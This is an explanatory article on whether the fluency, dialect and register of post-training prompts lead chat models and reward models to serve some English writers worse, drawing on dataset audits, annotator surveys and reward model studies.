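# How the fluency and style of training prompts affect which users language models serve well

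## How chat models learn from prompts and ranked answers

A chat model is a large language model that answers what people type to it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. They then tune it on a far smaller collection of prompts, example answers, and judgments of which answer is better. A prompt is the text that a user, a paid annotator or a program gives the model to answer. Researchers have begun to ask whether these collections contain too much fluent, formal, American English, and whether people who write differently get worse answers as a result. Evidence that some users get worse answers is fairly easy to find, but there is much less evidence that the prompts are the cause.

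### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a poor assistant after only its first stage of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France. The model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything developers do after this first stage to make the model useful.

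*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work builds on this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and began with instruction tuning, which means training a model to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves. OpenAI's customers had typed the rest into a trial page.

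In this kind of training, Lambert explains, developers normally leave the prompt out of the error calculation, so the model practises responding to users' writing rather than imitating it. If the collection contains hardly any Nigerian English prompts, the model gets hardly any practice at answering them, whatever it may have learned from the web beforehand.

Next the contractors produced preference data, which pairs each prompt with two or more answers and a judgment of which is better. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers each (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). The person ranking the answers was not the person who had written the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the writer meant and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that the contractors' guesses might differ from what the user wanted. An unusually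 worded prompt that a contractor finds hard to read is therefore either ranked based on a guess about its meaning or left out of the data.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Contractors cannot rank every answer a model will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual link between these scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

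$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better answer 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made come out as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

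Here *y_w* is the answer people preferred, *y_l* is the one they rejected, and 𝔼 means an average over *D*, the collection of prompts and comparisons.

Preference tuning then trains the chat model towards high-scoring answers. When a reward model supplies the scores, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chat model, written π, draws a prompt from the collection, writes an answer and receives a score. The aim is

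$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{start}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers add this penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut, DPO, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model directly from the pairs, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO's error is also an average over *D*.

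Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best attainable model. If a reward model took two points off every answer to a prompt in African American English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans, the best model RLHF could produce would stay the same. To do damage through this objective, the reward model has to rank the answers to such a prompt wrongly, or score them so similarly that training has little to learn from. A flat deduction can matter in rejection sampling, where the chat model writes many answers and developers tune it on the ones with the highest scores. Lambert describes a version that keeps the top scorers across all prompts, and there the deduction would push African American English out of the training set.

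Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. By 2026, according to Lambert, models write most of the example answers and some of the prompts, and several developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. All of these methods still use a collection of prompts, and each prompt usually counts equally. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a paper on sampling for reinforcement learning, notes that in practice the average is often taken uniformly over the training set. Each group of users is then weighted by its share of the prompts.

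### What an average can do to a small group

Say that 95% of the prompts come from group A and 5% from group B, who word things differently. Some adjustment to the model would raise the average reward on A's prompts by 0.01 and lower it on B's by 0.10. The effect on the overall average is

0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0095 − 0.0050 = +0.0045

If we ignore the drift penalty, training favors the adjustment even though B loses ten times as much per prompt as A gains. It would do so as long as B's loss per prompt stayed below 0.19. If B supplied more than one prompt in eleven, the same adjustment would lower the average, and training would work against it.

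Nothing in the objective ties A's gain to B's loss, although the 95/5 arithmetic assumes they come together. The ideal solution given by Rafailov and colleagues shifts the starting model's probabilities towards higher-reward answers separately for each prompt, and the shares of A and B do not appear in the calculation. A model flexible enough to treat the two groups' prompts differently could therefore improve for A without getting worse for B. The arithmetic applies only where something forces the model to treat both groups alike, such as too little capacity to fit everyone or too short a training run.

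Because B's examples are also few, however, a large model can get every one of them right in training and still learn too little to handle the next prompt from B. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports both failures in one set of experiments. The researchers trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on 4,795 photographs, of which only 56 showed a waterbird against a land background. After full training, the network classified every training photograph correctly, but on new photographs it scored 97.3% overall and 60.0% on the worst-served group. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training photograph. Average accuracy on new photographs was still 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst-served group fell to 35.7% on the training photographs and 21.3%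 on new ones. Stopping the training early had a similar effect. This is relevant to reward models because developers commonly make only one pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting.

It is unclear how far this applies to chat models. Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers, and their rare groups were exceptions to a pattern in the rest of the data, such as landbirds pictured against water when most birds pictured there were waterbirds. A rare dialect need not contradict anything a model learned from common wording, so the model's skills may transfer to it. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though over 96% of its data was English. But it also tended to accept false premises in questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because too few training prompts contained them. The number of training prompts in a dialect is therefore not enough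 to predict whether skills will transfer to it.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the setting of interest, with 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. A single reward model trained on all the raters' choices agreed with one group 56.2% of the time and with the other two only 40 to 41%, below the 50% expected by chance. But the groups differed in which answers they preferred (short, detailed or technical), not in how they worded prompts. Each group also had 20 raters, so the result is better evidence about conflicting preferences than about the effect of belonging to a rare group.

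B could also lose some of its few examples to rare wording. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to a prompt and learn from the differences in their scores. *Reinforce-Ada* points out that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers score alike. A prompt that the model misreads every time would have this effect, at least until developers sampled enough answers to get a good one. Experiments would be needed to show whether unusual wording makes such prompts more common.

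### Four ways for a request to differ

The phrase "people who write differently" covers several kinds of difference. The following request is in Standard American English, the variety that American schools teach and treat as the norm: "My landlord in Ohio is still holding my deposit, and he is never home when I call. What should I write to him?" Each version below changes mainly one thing about it.

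| What changes | The request |
|---|---|
| Fluency | My landlord in Ohio still hold my deposite, and when I am call he never in home. What I should write to him? |
| Dialect | My landlord in Ohio still holding my deposit, and he don't never be home when I call. What should I write to him? |
| Register | hey so my landlord in ohio is STILL sitting on my deposit and he's never home when i call. what do i even write him |
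| Subject matter | My landlord in Lagos is still holding my deposit, and he is never home when I call. What should I write to him? |

Fluency is how well a writer commands the language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) split it into five skills, each scored from 1 to 4: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (meaning grammar) and mechanics. Content covers how fully a writer develops an idea, and it is hard to vary without changing the request, because a writer who develops an idea less may also be asking for less.

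The dialect version contains no mistakes. African American English allows speakers to leave out "is" before "holding", and it uses "be" to show that something happens habitually. Dialects are regular enough for software to imitate. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to English dialects, used a program that turns standard text into Australian, Indian or Northern British English by applying features from a catalogue of dialect grammar, though it failed on some texts. Dialect and fluency are harder to separate than the table suggests, since a writer's first language also affects their English in regular ways.

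Register is the variety of language a writer chooses for an occasion, and researchers easily confuse it with dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticizes a widely used set of tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard equivalent. The crowdworkers who wrote the equivalents were told to change vocabulary and formality as well as grammar, so a model that treats the two versions differently might be reacting to any of these. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) took 260 of these pairs and added two Nigerian versions of each, aiming to hold content constant so that only dialect could explain a difference. This is the right design, but it inherits the formality problem. A language model also wrote the Nigerian versions, so they show what a model has learned about those varieties.

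Changing a prompt's subject matter changes the correct answer, because Lagos and Ohio, for example, have different tenancy laws. A model with less information about Lagos law than about Ohio law will serve a Lagos tenant worse, even if the tenant writes flawless Standard American English.

### Worse service and demeaning treatment

The model might give the tenant worse service by misreading the request or drafting a useless letter. Or it might draft an excellent letter but treat the tenant demeaningly, by being condescending or parodying the tenant's dialect. Either harm can occur without the other, so a test for one provides little evidence about the other. Some of the audits that *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* reviews gave models paired tweets and asked them to match the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. These audits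 detect prejudice about the writers but don't measure whether the model would have helped them with a letter. Zhou and colleagues argue that service is also worse when a user gets a good answer only after extra rounds of correction, because those rounds take time.

### The claim under test

The suspicion about training prompts is a chain of four claims:

1. The prompts are skewed. Compared with what users write, the collections hold too little of some kinds of English (*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted 76% American forms across 21 public post-training datasets).
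2. The training signal is worse for rare wording, because the model sees few examples of it, annotators misjudge it, or the reward model puts the answers in the wrong order.
3. The model therefore answers such wording worse than it answers the same request in common wording.
4. Particular users lose by it, because they do write this way and bear the cost in bad answers or extra work.

Zhou and colleagues found lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts across 34 models, but this doesn't show that post-training prompts caused the gap. The text that models learn from before post-training could also contribute, since it favors American forms in all six of the collections that *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* examined. Some badly organized requests are also harder to answer, for a person as much as for a model. Testing whether post-training prompts cause the gap would require changing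 them, keeping the rest of the training fixed, and measuring whether the gap changes.

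## What audits find in the prompts and who wrote them

Whether the prompts are skewed depends on where developers get them, because each source draws on different writers. Developers pay annotators to write prompts, keep records of what customers type, collect conversations from public chat sites, rework older research datasets into instructions, and have language models write new ones. Published collections often include little information about the writers, so researchers have to rely partly on the wording of the prompts and partly on surveys of the people developers hired.

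### Where prompts come from

In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) catalogued 129 public datasets with more than 673 million entries in total. They labelled 52 as mainly human-written, 41 as mainly machine-written and 35 as reworkings of earlier material, and could not classify the remaining one. These counts give a dataset of a thousand prompts the same weight as one of millions. Only 16 of the datasets include rankings, ratings or other signals that preference tuning could use, and the catalogue excludes companies' private data, so it is a better guide to instruction tuning than to preference tuning.

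Paid annotators are people who can join a crowdwork platform, pass its screening and follow written instructions. Some developers use their own staff instead, as the software company Databricks did for Dolly 15k, a set of about 15,000 prompts and answers. Both groups write prompts because someone asked them to, so they may write differently than they would if they needed the answer.

Customer logs, which supplied many of InstructGPT's prompts, are closer to natural wording, but they contain prompts only from people who already use the product. A satisfied customer might have left hundreds of prompts, while someone who tried the model once and gave up because it misread them would have left one or two.

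*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes three well-known collections of data from public chat sites (Chatbot Arena, LMSYS-1M and WildChat) as covering narrow communities and leaning towards coding and other practical tasks.

Generating prompts by machine adds no new writers. A model produced about 82,600 prompts with answers for Self-Instruct, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed closely. Reworked datasets have few writers for their size. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, has about 3.1 million rows built from some 1,600 language-processing tasks, so one researcher's phrasing of a task can recur in thousands of rows.

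### Counting American and British words

The broadest audit of wording is *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, by Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei. They compiled 1,813 pairs of words in which one form is American and the other British. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling (color and colour) and 275 are different words for the same thing (elevator and lift). They then counted every occurrence of either form in 21 public post-training datasets. The American share is

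$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}}$$

where *f* is the number of times a form occurs. Across 11.6 million samples they found 28.9 million matches, of which 76% were American.

| Type of post-training data | Matches | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, general | 16.3 million | 76% |
| Instruction tuning, mixtures of research tasks | 6.6 million | 72% |
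| Instruction tuning, chat conversations | 1.2 million | 84% |
| Instruction tuning, human feedback | 0.06 million | 83% |
| Preference, reward-model and safety data | 4.7 million | 81% |

American forms were the majority in all 21 datasets, from 65% in Dolly 15k to 90% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct. OpenOrca, Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN supply about 60% of the matches and are each between 70% and 73% American, so they largely determine the overall figure. With every dataset weighted equally, the average is about 80%.

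Common words also count for more than rare ones when all the words are pooled. If a dataset has 90 uses of "color", 10 of "colour", 400 of "elevator" and 600 of "lift", the two pairs are 90% and 40% American. Their average is 65%, but the pooled figure is 45%. Nayeem and Rafiei report both kinds of figure. Averaged over pairs, the 21 datasets are 89% American in spelling and 76% in vocabulary.

These percentages don't measure the share of American writers. Dolly has the lowest score, though the staff of an American company wrote it. Some of its entries include passages from Wikipedia, which has a relatively high share of British forms, and this may partly explain the score. Some words are also assigned to the wrong variety of English. When an American writes about lifting a box, *lift* counts as British, and when a British programmer writes about a computer program, *program* counts as American.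 Nayeem and Rafiei dropped the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because "post" there usually meant something on a website, but they otherwise counted words without looking at the context. I trust the direction of the result, which is the same in every dataset, more than its exact size.

Pretraining text also leans towards American forms. In six pretraining corpora, Nayeem and Rafiei found American shares of 73% to 87% for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. They also scored short runs of words by how often each appears in American and in British books, which picks up differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". By that measure, the corpora were 72% to 80% American. The most comparable figures for post-training data, the averages over pairs (89% and 76%), suggest that it is somewhat more American than the web.

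### The counts mix prompts with answers

The audit gives one figure per dataset and does not separate prompts from answers. This is a serious gap for a claim about prompts, because answers are usually much longer. In PRISM, for example, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected, the 27,172 prompts average 13 words and the 68,371 model answers average 89. The prompts total about 350,000 words and the answers 6.1 million, so prompts are between 5% and 6% of the text.

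Suppose a dataset has these proportions, matches are spread evenly through it, and 80% of the matches in the answers are American. The dataset would score about 76% if every match in the prompts were British and 81% if every one were American, so the prompts barely affect the total. PRISM is not one of the 21 datasets, and many of those have longer prompts, but the same problem arises wherever answers make up most of the words.

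In many datasets, models also write the answers. Nayeem and Rafiei removed every question that contained a word from their list, then asked ten models to answer the rest in "English". Between 66% and 79% of the answers leaned American. So when a dataset full of model answers scores as American, the score partly reflects the models that wrote the answers.

Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate the answers but only to respond to the prompts. So the 76% figure is decent evidence about the English a model learns to write, but it only weakly indicates what kind of English the model practises answering.

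### Why spelling says little about fluency

The list contains only correct forms, so the count leaves out misspellings such as "coulor". A Nigerian lawyer who writes flawless formal English will write "colour", and an American who struggles with grammar may still write "color". The American share could therefore stay the same even if beginners' writing replaced half the prompts in a dataset.

The list also does not detect the grammar of African American English. The four versions of the request about a landlord's deposit would probably add nothing to the count, because none of them has an obvious word from the list. The audit therefore cannot show how rare African American English is in preference data.

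Nayeem and Rafiei note that schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand largely follow British conventions. The 24% of matches that are British therefore represent all these countries as well as Britain, and there is no way to separate them by country in the audit.

### Who took part in early feedback studies

Surveys of annotators describe the people, so readers can only guess how those people write. Kirk and colleagues compared their own participants with those of five early projects: OpenAI's work on summarizing text, InstructGPT, an assistant built by Anthropic, an Anthropic study in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and a dialogue system from DeepMind.

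| Project | People who gave details | Where they lived | Had a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 21 | 60% US | 85% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 17% US, 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh | 89% |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 28 | 100% US | 71% |
| Anthropic harm testing, 2022 | 115 | 100% US | 64% |
| DeepMind dialogue, 2022 | 533 | 100% UK | 100% |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK | 59% |

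In the InstructGPT row, more of the contractors who answered the survey lived in the Philippines and Bangladesh than in the United States. But only 19 of about 40 contractors answered it, and OpenAI's customers had written many of the prompts whose answers the contractors ranked. A Bangladeshi contractor who ranks answers to an American's question adds a judgment to the data without adding any Bangladeshi wording to the prompts.

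Education is more consistent across the projects. Most respondents in each one had a degree, which is a rough sign of practice in formal writing. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its labelers as varied in background but "more likely to be White and American". It also argues that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

Anthropic's assistant is the clearest case of a narrow pool. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build their models, reports that Anthropic mainly hired highly rated US workers through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. It then selected the most prolific, without filtering for the quality or consistency of their judgments. Twenty-eight people contributed more than 80% of the feedback, of whom 68% were White and one (3.6%) was Black. Race is a poor guide to dialect, since many Black Americans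 do not speak African American English and some other people do. Still, a pool like this is unlikely to have produced many prompts in African American English.

Much less information is available about later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, *Decoding Alignment* found only general statements that Anthropic works with several platforms, which hire and manage the workers. It is unclear whether today's worker pools resemble those of 2022.

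### How PRISM recruited

PRISM was an attempt to do better, and Kirk and colleagues documented who was left out. They recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. In the United States and Britain, they matched their samples to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to models about subjects they chose.

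However, the instructions were in English, and participants had to be fluent in English to take part. In the final sample, 59% called themselves native speakers, 27% fluent and 11% advanced. Only 49 people, about 3%, described their English as intermediate or basic. These are self-ratings, and a native speaker may write badly, but a dataset collected this way can include people from many countries and still contain very little hesitant English.

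The sample also has geographic gaps. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but nobody in the sample lived in either country. People who have moved abroad may well write differently from those who stayed. Kirk and colleagues say they have no information about which varieties of English the dataset contains.

The researchers examined whether different people raise different subjects, since this could be confused with differences in wording. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted the topic. About 11% of the tested associations were statistically significant. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as mixed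 as random sampling would produce. So a wider pool of writers changes what people ask, but less than one might expect, and much of what they ask overlaps.

### What the survey of prompt datasets measures

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a grammatical description of prompts. They used software to label parts of speech and the grammatical links between words in seven English datasets, including Dolly, ShareGPT and the user messages in OpenAssistant, a set of volunteered conversations. They recorded how often each label occurs, common word sequences and the range of vocabulary.

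The prompts contain more questions and commands than ordinary prose. Pronouns make up 8.7% of the OpenAssistant messages and 5.8% of ShareGPT, while proper nouns make up 12.7% of Dolly. One frequent sequence in ShareGPT is "please write in English language", which may come from people who learned English later in life, or from a single popular template that was copied many times.

None of these is a direct measure of fluency. The closest is a label the software applies when it cannot identify how a word relates to the rest of the sentence. The label covers 5.8% of the words in ShareGPT and 0.7% in Dolly. Broken grammar, lists, fragments of code and technical phrases could all trigger it, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to technical noun phrases and terse commands. To tell a programmer's shorthand from a learner's mistakes, someone would have to read the prompts and score them,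 as Zhou, Lin and Jurgens did with their five writing skills. Zhang and colleagues caution that their collection is mostly English from Western platforms and may reflect technically skilled users.

### How selection narrows the mix

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They remove duplicates, prompts in other languages and prompts that look useless, and each step can remove some writers' prompts more often than others'.

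The simplest example is a language filter. Software estimates the probability that a text is English, and the developer discards texts that fall below a threshold. Short texts are harder to classify, and unusual spellings or borrowed words lower the estimate. Kirk and colleagues ran such a program over PRISM. It classified 2.3% of the prompts as something other than English, compared with 0.3% of the longer descriptions that participants had written of themselves. Some of the flagged prompts were in Spanish or another language, but the researchers found that many had been flagged by mistake. They kept the text and published the labels alongside it. A developer who used the same program as a filter would have discarded some English prompts. Kirk and colleagues do not report who wrote the misclassified prompts, although earlier research cited by Nayeem and Rafiei found that language identification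 works less well on African American English.

Perplexity filters discard text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Garbled text scores high, which is why developers might want the filter, but so does good text in a variety the model has seldom read. Nayeem and Rafiei compared short sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", keeping only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. In five models that had not yet been through post-training, the British version cost an extra 0.19 to 0.30 per token. Put into the formula, that raises perplexity by 21% to 35%.

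One British spelling would matter far less in a prompt of ordinary length. If it adds 0.2 to the average loss per token in a six-token sentence, the total increase is 1.2, which raises perplexity by only about 2% when spread over 60 tokens. A dialect or a learner's grammar can affect nearly every clause, so it may raise perplexity more than a single "colour" would. This is an inference from the formula, and testing it would require running a real filter on prompts from different writers.

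Quality scores are harder to assess because "quality" can mean many things. A developer might ask a model to rate each prompt, or keep only prompts that tend to get good answers. The second method could favor tidy prompts. Zhang and colleagues studied 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and found that GPT-4 gave lower ratings to answers when the prompts had more words that the grammar software could not classify. The correlation was −0.32, or −0.21 after adjusting for length. In a dataset with human ratings, the correlation no longer held after the same adjustment, so how GPT-4 rates answers may partly explain the pattern. The researchers warn that classifiers trained on such features may penalize people who learned English as another language, newcomers, and users of assistive technology.

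This worry is older than chat models. Kirk and colleagues observe that technology companies often set narrow specifications for what counts as high-quality language. Among the work they cite is a 2022 paper by Gururangan and others on the selection of training text, with the title *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

Small differences accumulate over several filters. Suppose that 10% of the collected prompts come from group B, that three filters each keep 98% of the prompts from everyone else, and that each keeps 85% of B's. The survivors are

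$$0.90 \times 0.98^3 \approx 0.847 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.10 \times 0.85^3 \approx 0.061$$

so B's share falls from 10% to 6.8%. The rates are only illustrative, but the fall is enough to cross the one-in-eleven threshold in the earlier example: at 10% training would have worked against the adjustment that hurt B, and at 6.8% it would favor it.

Machine-written prompts can narrow the mix again. A developer gives a model some example prompts, asks for similar ones, removes near-duplicates and poor results, and may use the rest as new examples. If the model standardizes spelling and grammar, the unusual wording in the original examples will get rarer with each round. The word counts offer some support for this. Alpaca and WizardLM Evol-Instruct, both largely machine-written, are 85% and 90% American, while the human-written Dolly is 65% and a set of preferences from the discussion site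 Reddit is 72%. But these datasets also differ in subject matter, and OpenAssistant, which people wrote, is 83%. A fair test would start from the same human prompts and compare the wording before and after a model rewrote or extended them.

### Overrepresented compared with whom?

A group is overrepresented if its share of the data is larger than its share of some comparison population. Audits measure the first share, but the comparison population is a choice. If half of the people a model is meant for write American forms, a 76% share of the data overrepresents them by a factor of about 1.5, but if 80% do, the same share slightly underrepresents them.

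One possible baseline is existing online English. By that standard, the post-training datasets are only mildly skewed, since web text is itself about three-quarters American in spelling. The comparison helps explain where the skew came from, but it is weak evidence that the data suits the model's users, because a few countries produce much of what is on the web.

Current users are the obvious reference for a company measuring how well it serves its customers, and the company can sample them from its own logs. But the model's performance affects who stays. If the model serves some writers badly and they leave, the training data will match the remaining users more closely, and the measured skew will shrink even though no one has been helped.

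Comparing prompt writers with all English speakers would be a much more demanding standard. Most English speakers learned it as an additional language, so even PRISM, with 59% native speakers, over-represents native speakers by that standard. But the standard also counts people who will never use a chat model or would rather use one in their first language.

I think the people a developer intends to serve are the best reference group for judging unequal service, because they include those whom a poor model has put off. A developer that offers its product in Lagos cannot excuse weak performance there by pointing out that few people in Lagos use it. Intended users who don't use the product leave no logs, so someone has to estimate how they would write, probably by recruiting them and asking. Even if each group's share of the training prompts matched its share of intended users, service could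 still be unequal, because a small group could supply too few prompts for the model to learn from.

Neither Nayeem and Rafiei nor Zhang and colleagues graded prompts for fluency, so we can't learn from their audits what share of preference prompts comes from less fluent writers. Indirect evidence makes it likely that such writers are underrepresented: early annotators were mostly graduates, PRISM screened for fluency, and common filters could plausibly remove awkward prompts more often than polished ones. But we can't tell from this evidence how large the shortfall is.

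## How reward models score the same request worded differently

A reward model trained on little African American English might inaccurately score answers to prompts written in it. Whether this hurts users depends on the kind of error.

### Which errors cancel

The proof by Rafailov and colleagues implies that a flat deduction from every answer to a dialect prompt leaves the best attainable model unchanged. If *c(x)* is the amount that a reward model adds to every score for prompt *x* (negative for a deduction), it drops out of the Bradley-Terry comparison:

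$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Training on pairs therefore does nothing to correct *c(x)*, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out.

The same amount also drops out when the chat model learns from the scores. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises the average score. Each answer contributes its score multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, so the contribution of *c(x)* is

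$$c(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; c(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training cannot make every answer more likely at once. Applying the same bonus or deduction to every answer therefore does not teach the model to favor any of them.

Suppose the model can write two letters for the tenant in Ohio, a useful one that it writes 40% of the time and a vague one that it writes 60% of the time. A single parameter sets these probabilities through the sigmoid function. As the parameter increases, the log-probability of the useful letter changes at a rate of 0.6 and that of the vague letter at a rate of −0.4. The push on the parameter is the sum of probability × score × rate over both letters.

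| Scores (useful, vague) | From the useful letter | From the vague letter | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.4 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.24 | +0.48 |
| 0 and −2 (three points off both) | 0 | 0.6 × (−2) × (−0.4) = 0.48 | +0.48 |
| 2 and 1 (gap halved) | 0.48 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| 1 and 2 (order reversed) | 0.24 | −0.48 | −0.24 |

Lowering both letters' scores by three points doesn't change how strongly training favors the higher-scoring letter. Halving the gap between the scores halves that effect, and scoring the vague letter above the other trains the model to write the vague one.

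A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out in the average update. A real update uses only a few sampled answers, so the constant can make it more or less noisy. Methods that subtract the average score of several answers to the same prompt remove the constant exactly.

### Filtering by absolute score

Rejection sampling across prompts is the exception, because a constant difference between the scores for two prompts can change which responses are kept. Suppose a developer has a useful letter and a vague letter for each of two tenants. The letters score 3 and 1 for the tenant who writes Standard American English, and 0 and −2 for the tenant who writes African American English. If the developer keeps the two highest-scoring letters, the training set includes the vague letter for the first tenant but not the useful letter for the second.

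Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much these constants affect selection, though they did not study dialect. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. They then subtracted the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score and selected again. The subtraction cannot change the order of answers to the same prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, depending on which of six reward models they used.

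Subtracting the averages also lowered the mean helpfulness rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed that information. A developer who used this method to remove a dialect penalty would probably see a similar drop in helpfulness. The effect of the choice of filter on the finished chat model is less clear. When the researchers tuned a small model on data filtered each way, they detected no difference, but their evaluation was too noisy to rule one out.

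The researchers also tested how much ordinary rewording changes a score. A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt, and the researchers scored the same answers under each. In seven reward models, the paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. However, a small change can reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal scores, and a language model's paraphrases are a poor substitute for prompts from dialect speakers.

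### Seventeen reward models and a translated benchmark

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of dialect in reward models. The researchers started with RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Some of these labels are based on human judgments, while others count the answer from a stronger model as the better one. The researchers removed examples containing code, because translating code would break it, which left 1,843 items.

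Researchers translated each prompt and both of its answers into African American English with two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is". Three speakers of the dialect had checked these rules, and each rule produced acceptable sentences at least 91.4% of the time. The second set changes spelling to imitate pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated its output at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

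The researchers ran 17 reward models on both versions and counted how often each model scored the better answer higher. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% on the original text. Every model did worse on the translated text, losing between 1 and 7 points, with an average loss of 4. The loss was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. Even the most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, lost 4 points, and the second most accurate lost 5.

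Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answers before and after translation. All 17 models scored the translated answers lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

This pattern did not hold for text that people wrote. The 2,365 pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English were mostly tweets with human rewrites. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. In another analysis, a classifier estimated how strongly each text resembled African American English. A stronger resemblance went with lower scores in nine models and higher scores in eight.

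The human-written texts are a weak test of reward models because they are tweets, which don't answer a prompt. The researchers had to leave the prompt blank, so the models had no request to score them against. Still, the mixed result makes it harder to conclude that reward models give lower scores to African American English as people write it. The lower scores may instead be due to what the translation rules produce.

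### Standard answers to dialect prompts

In a third experiment, Mire and colleagues kept the translated prompt fixed and compared a translated answer with the standard original. All 17 models scored the standard answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Because both answers are to the same prompt, this difference does not cancel out, and training would push a chat model that produced both towards the standard one.

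The dialect of the prompt barely changed the size of this preference. Averaged over the 17 models, the standard answer scored 0.57 standard deviations higher after a translated prompt and 0.62 higher after a standard one. The reward models gave almost no credit for answering in the prompt's dialect (mirroring).

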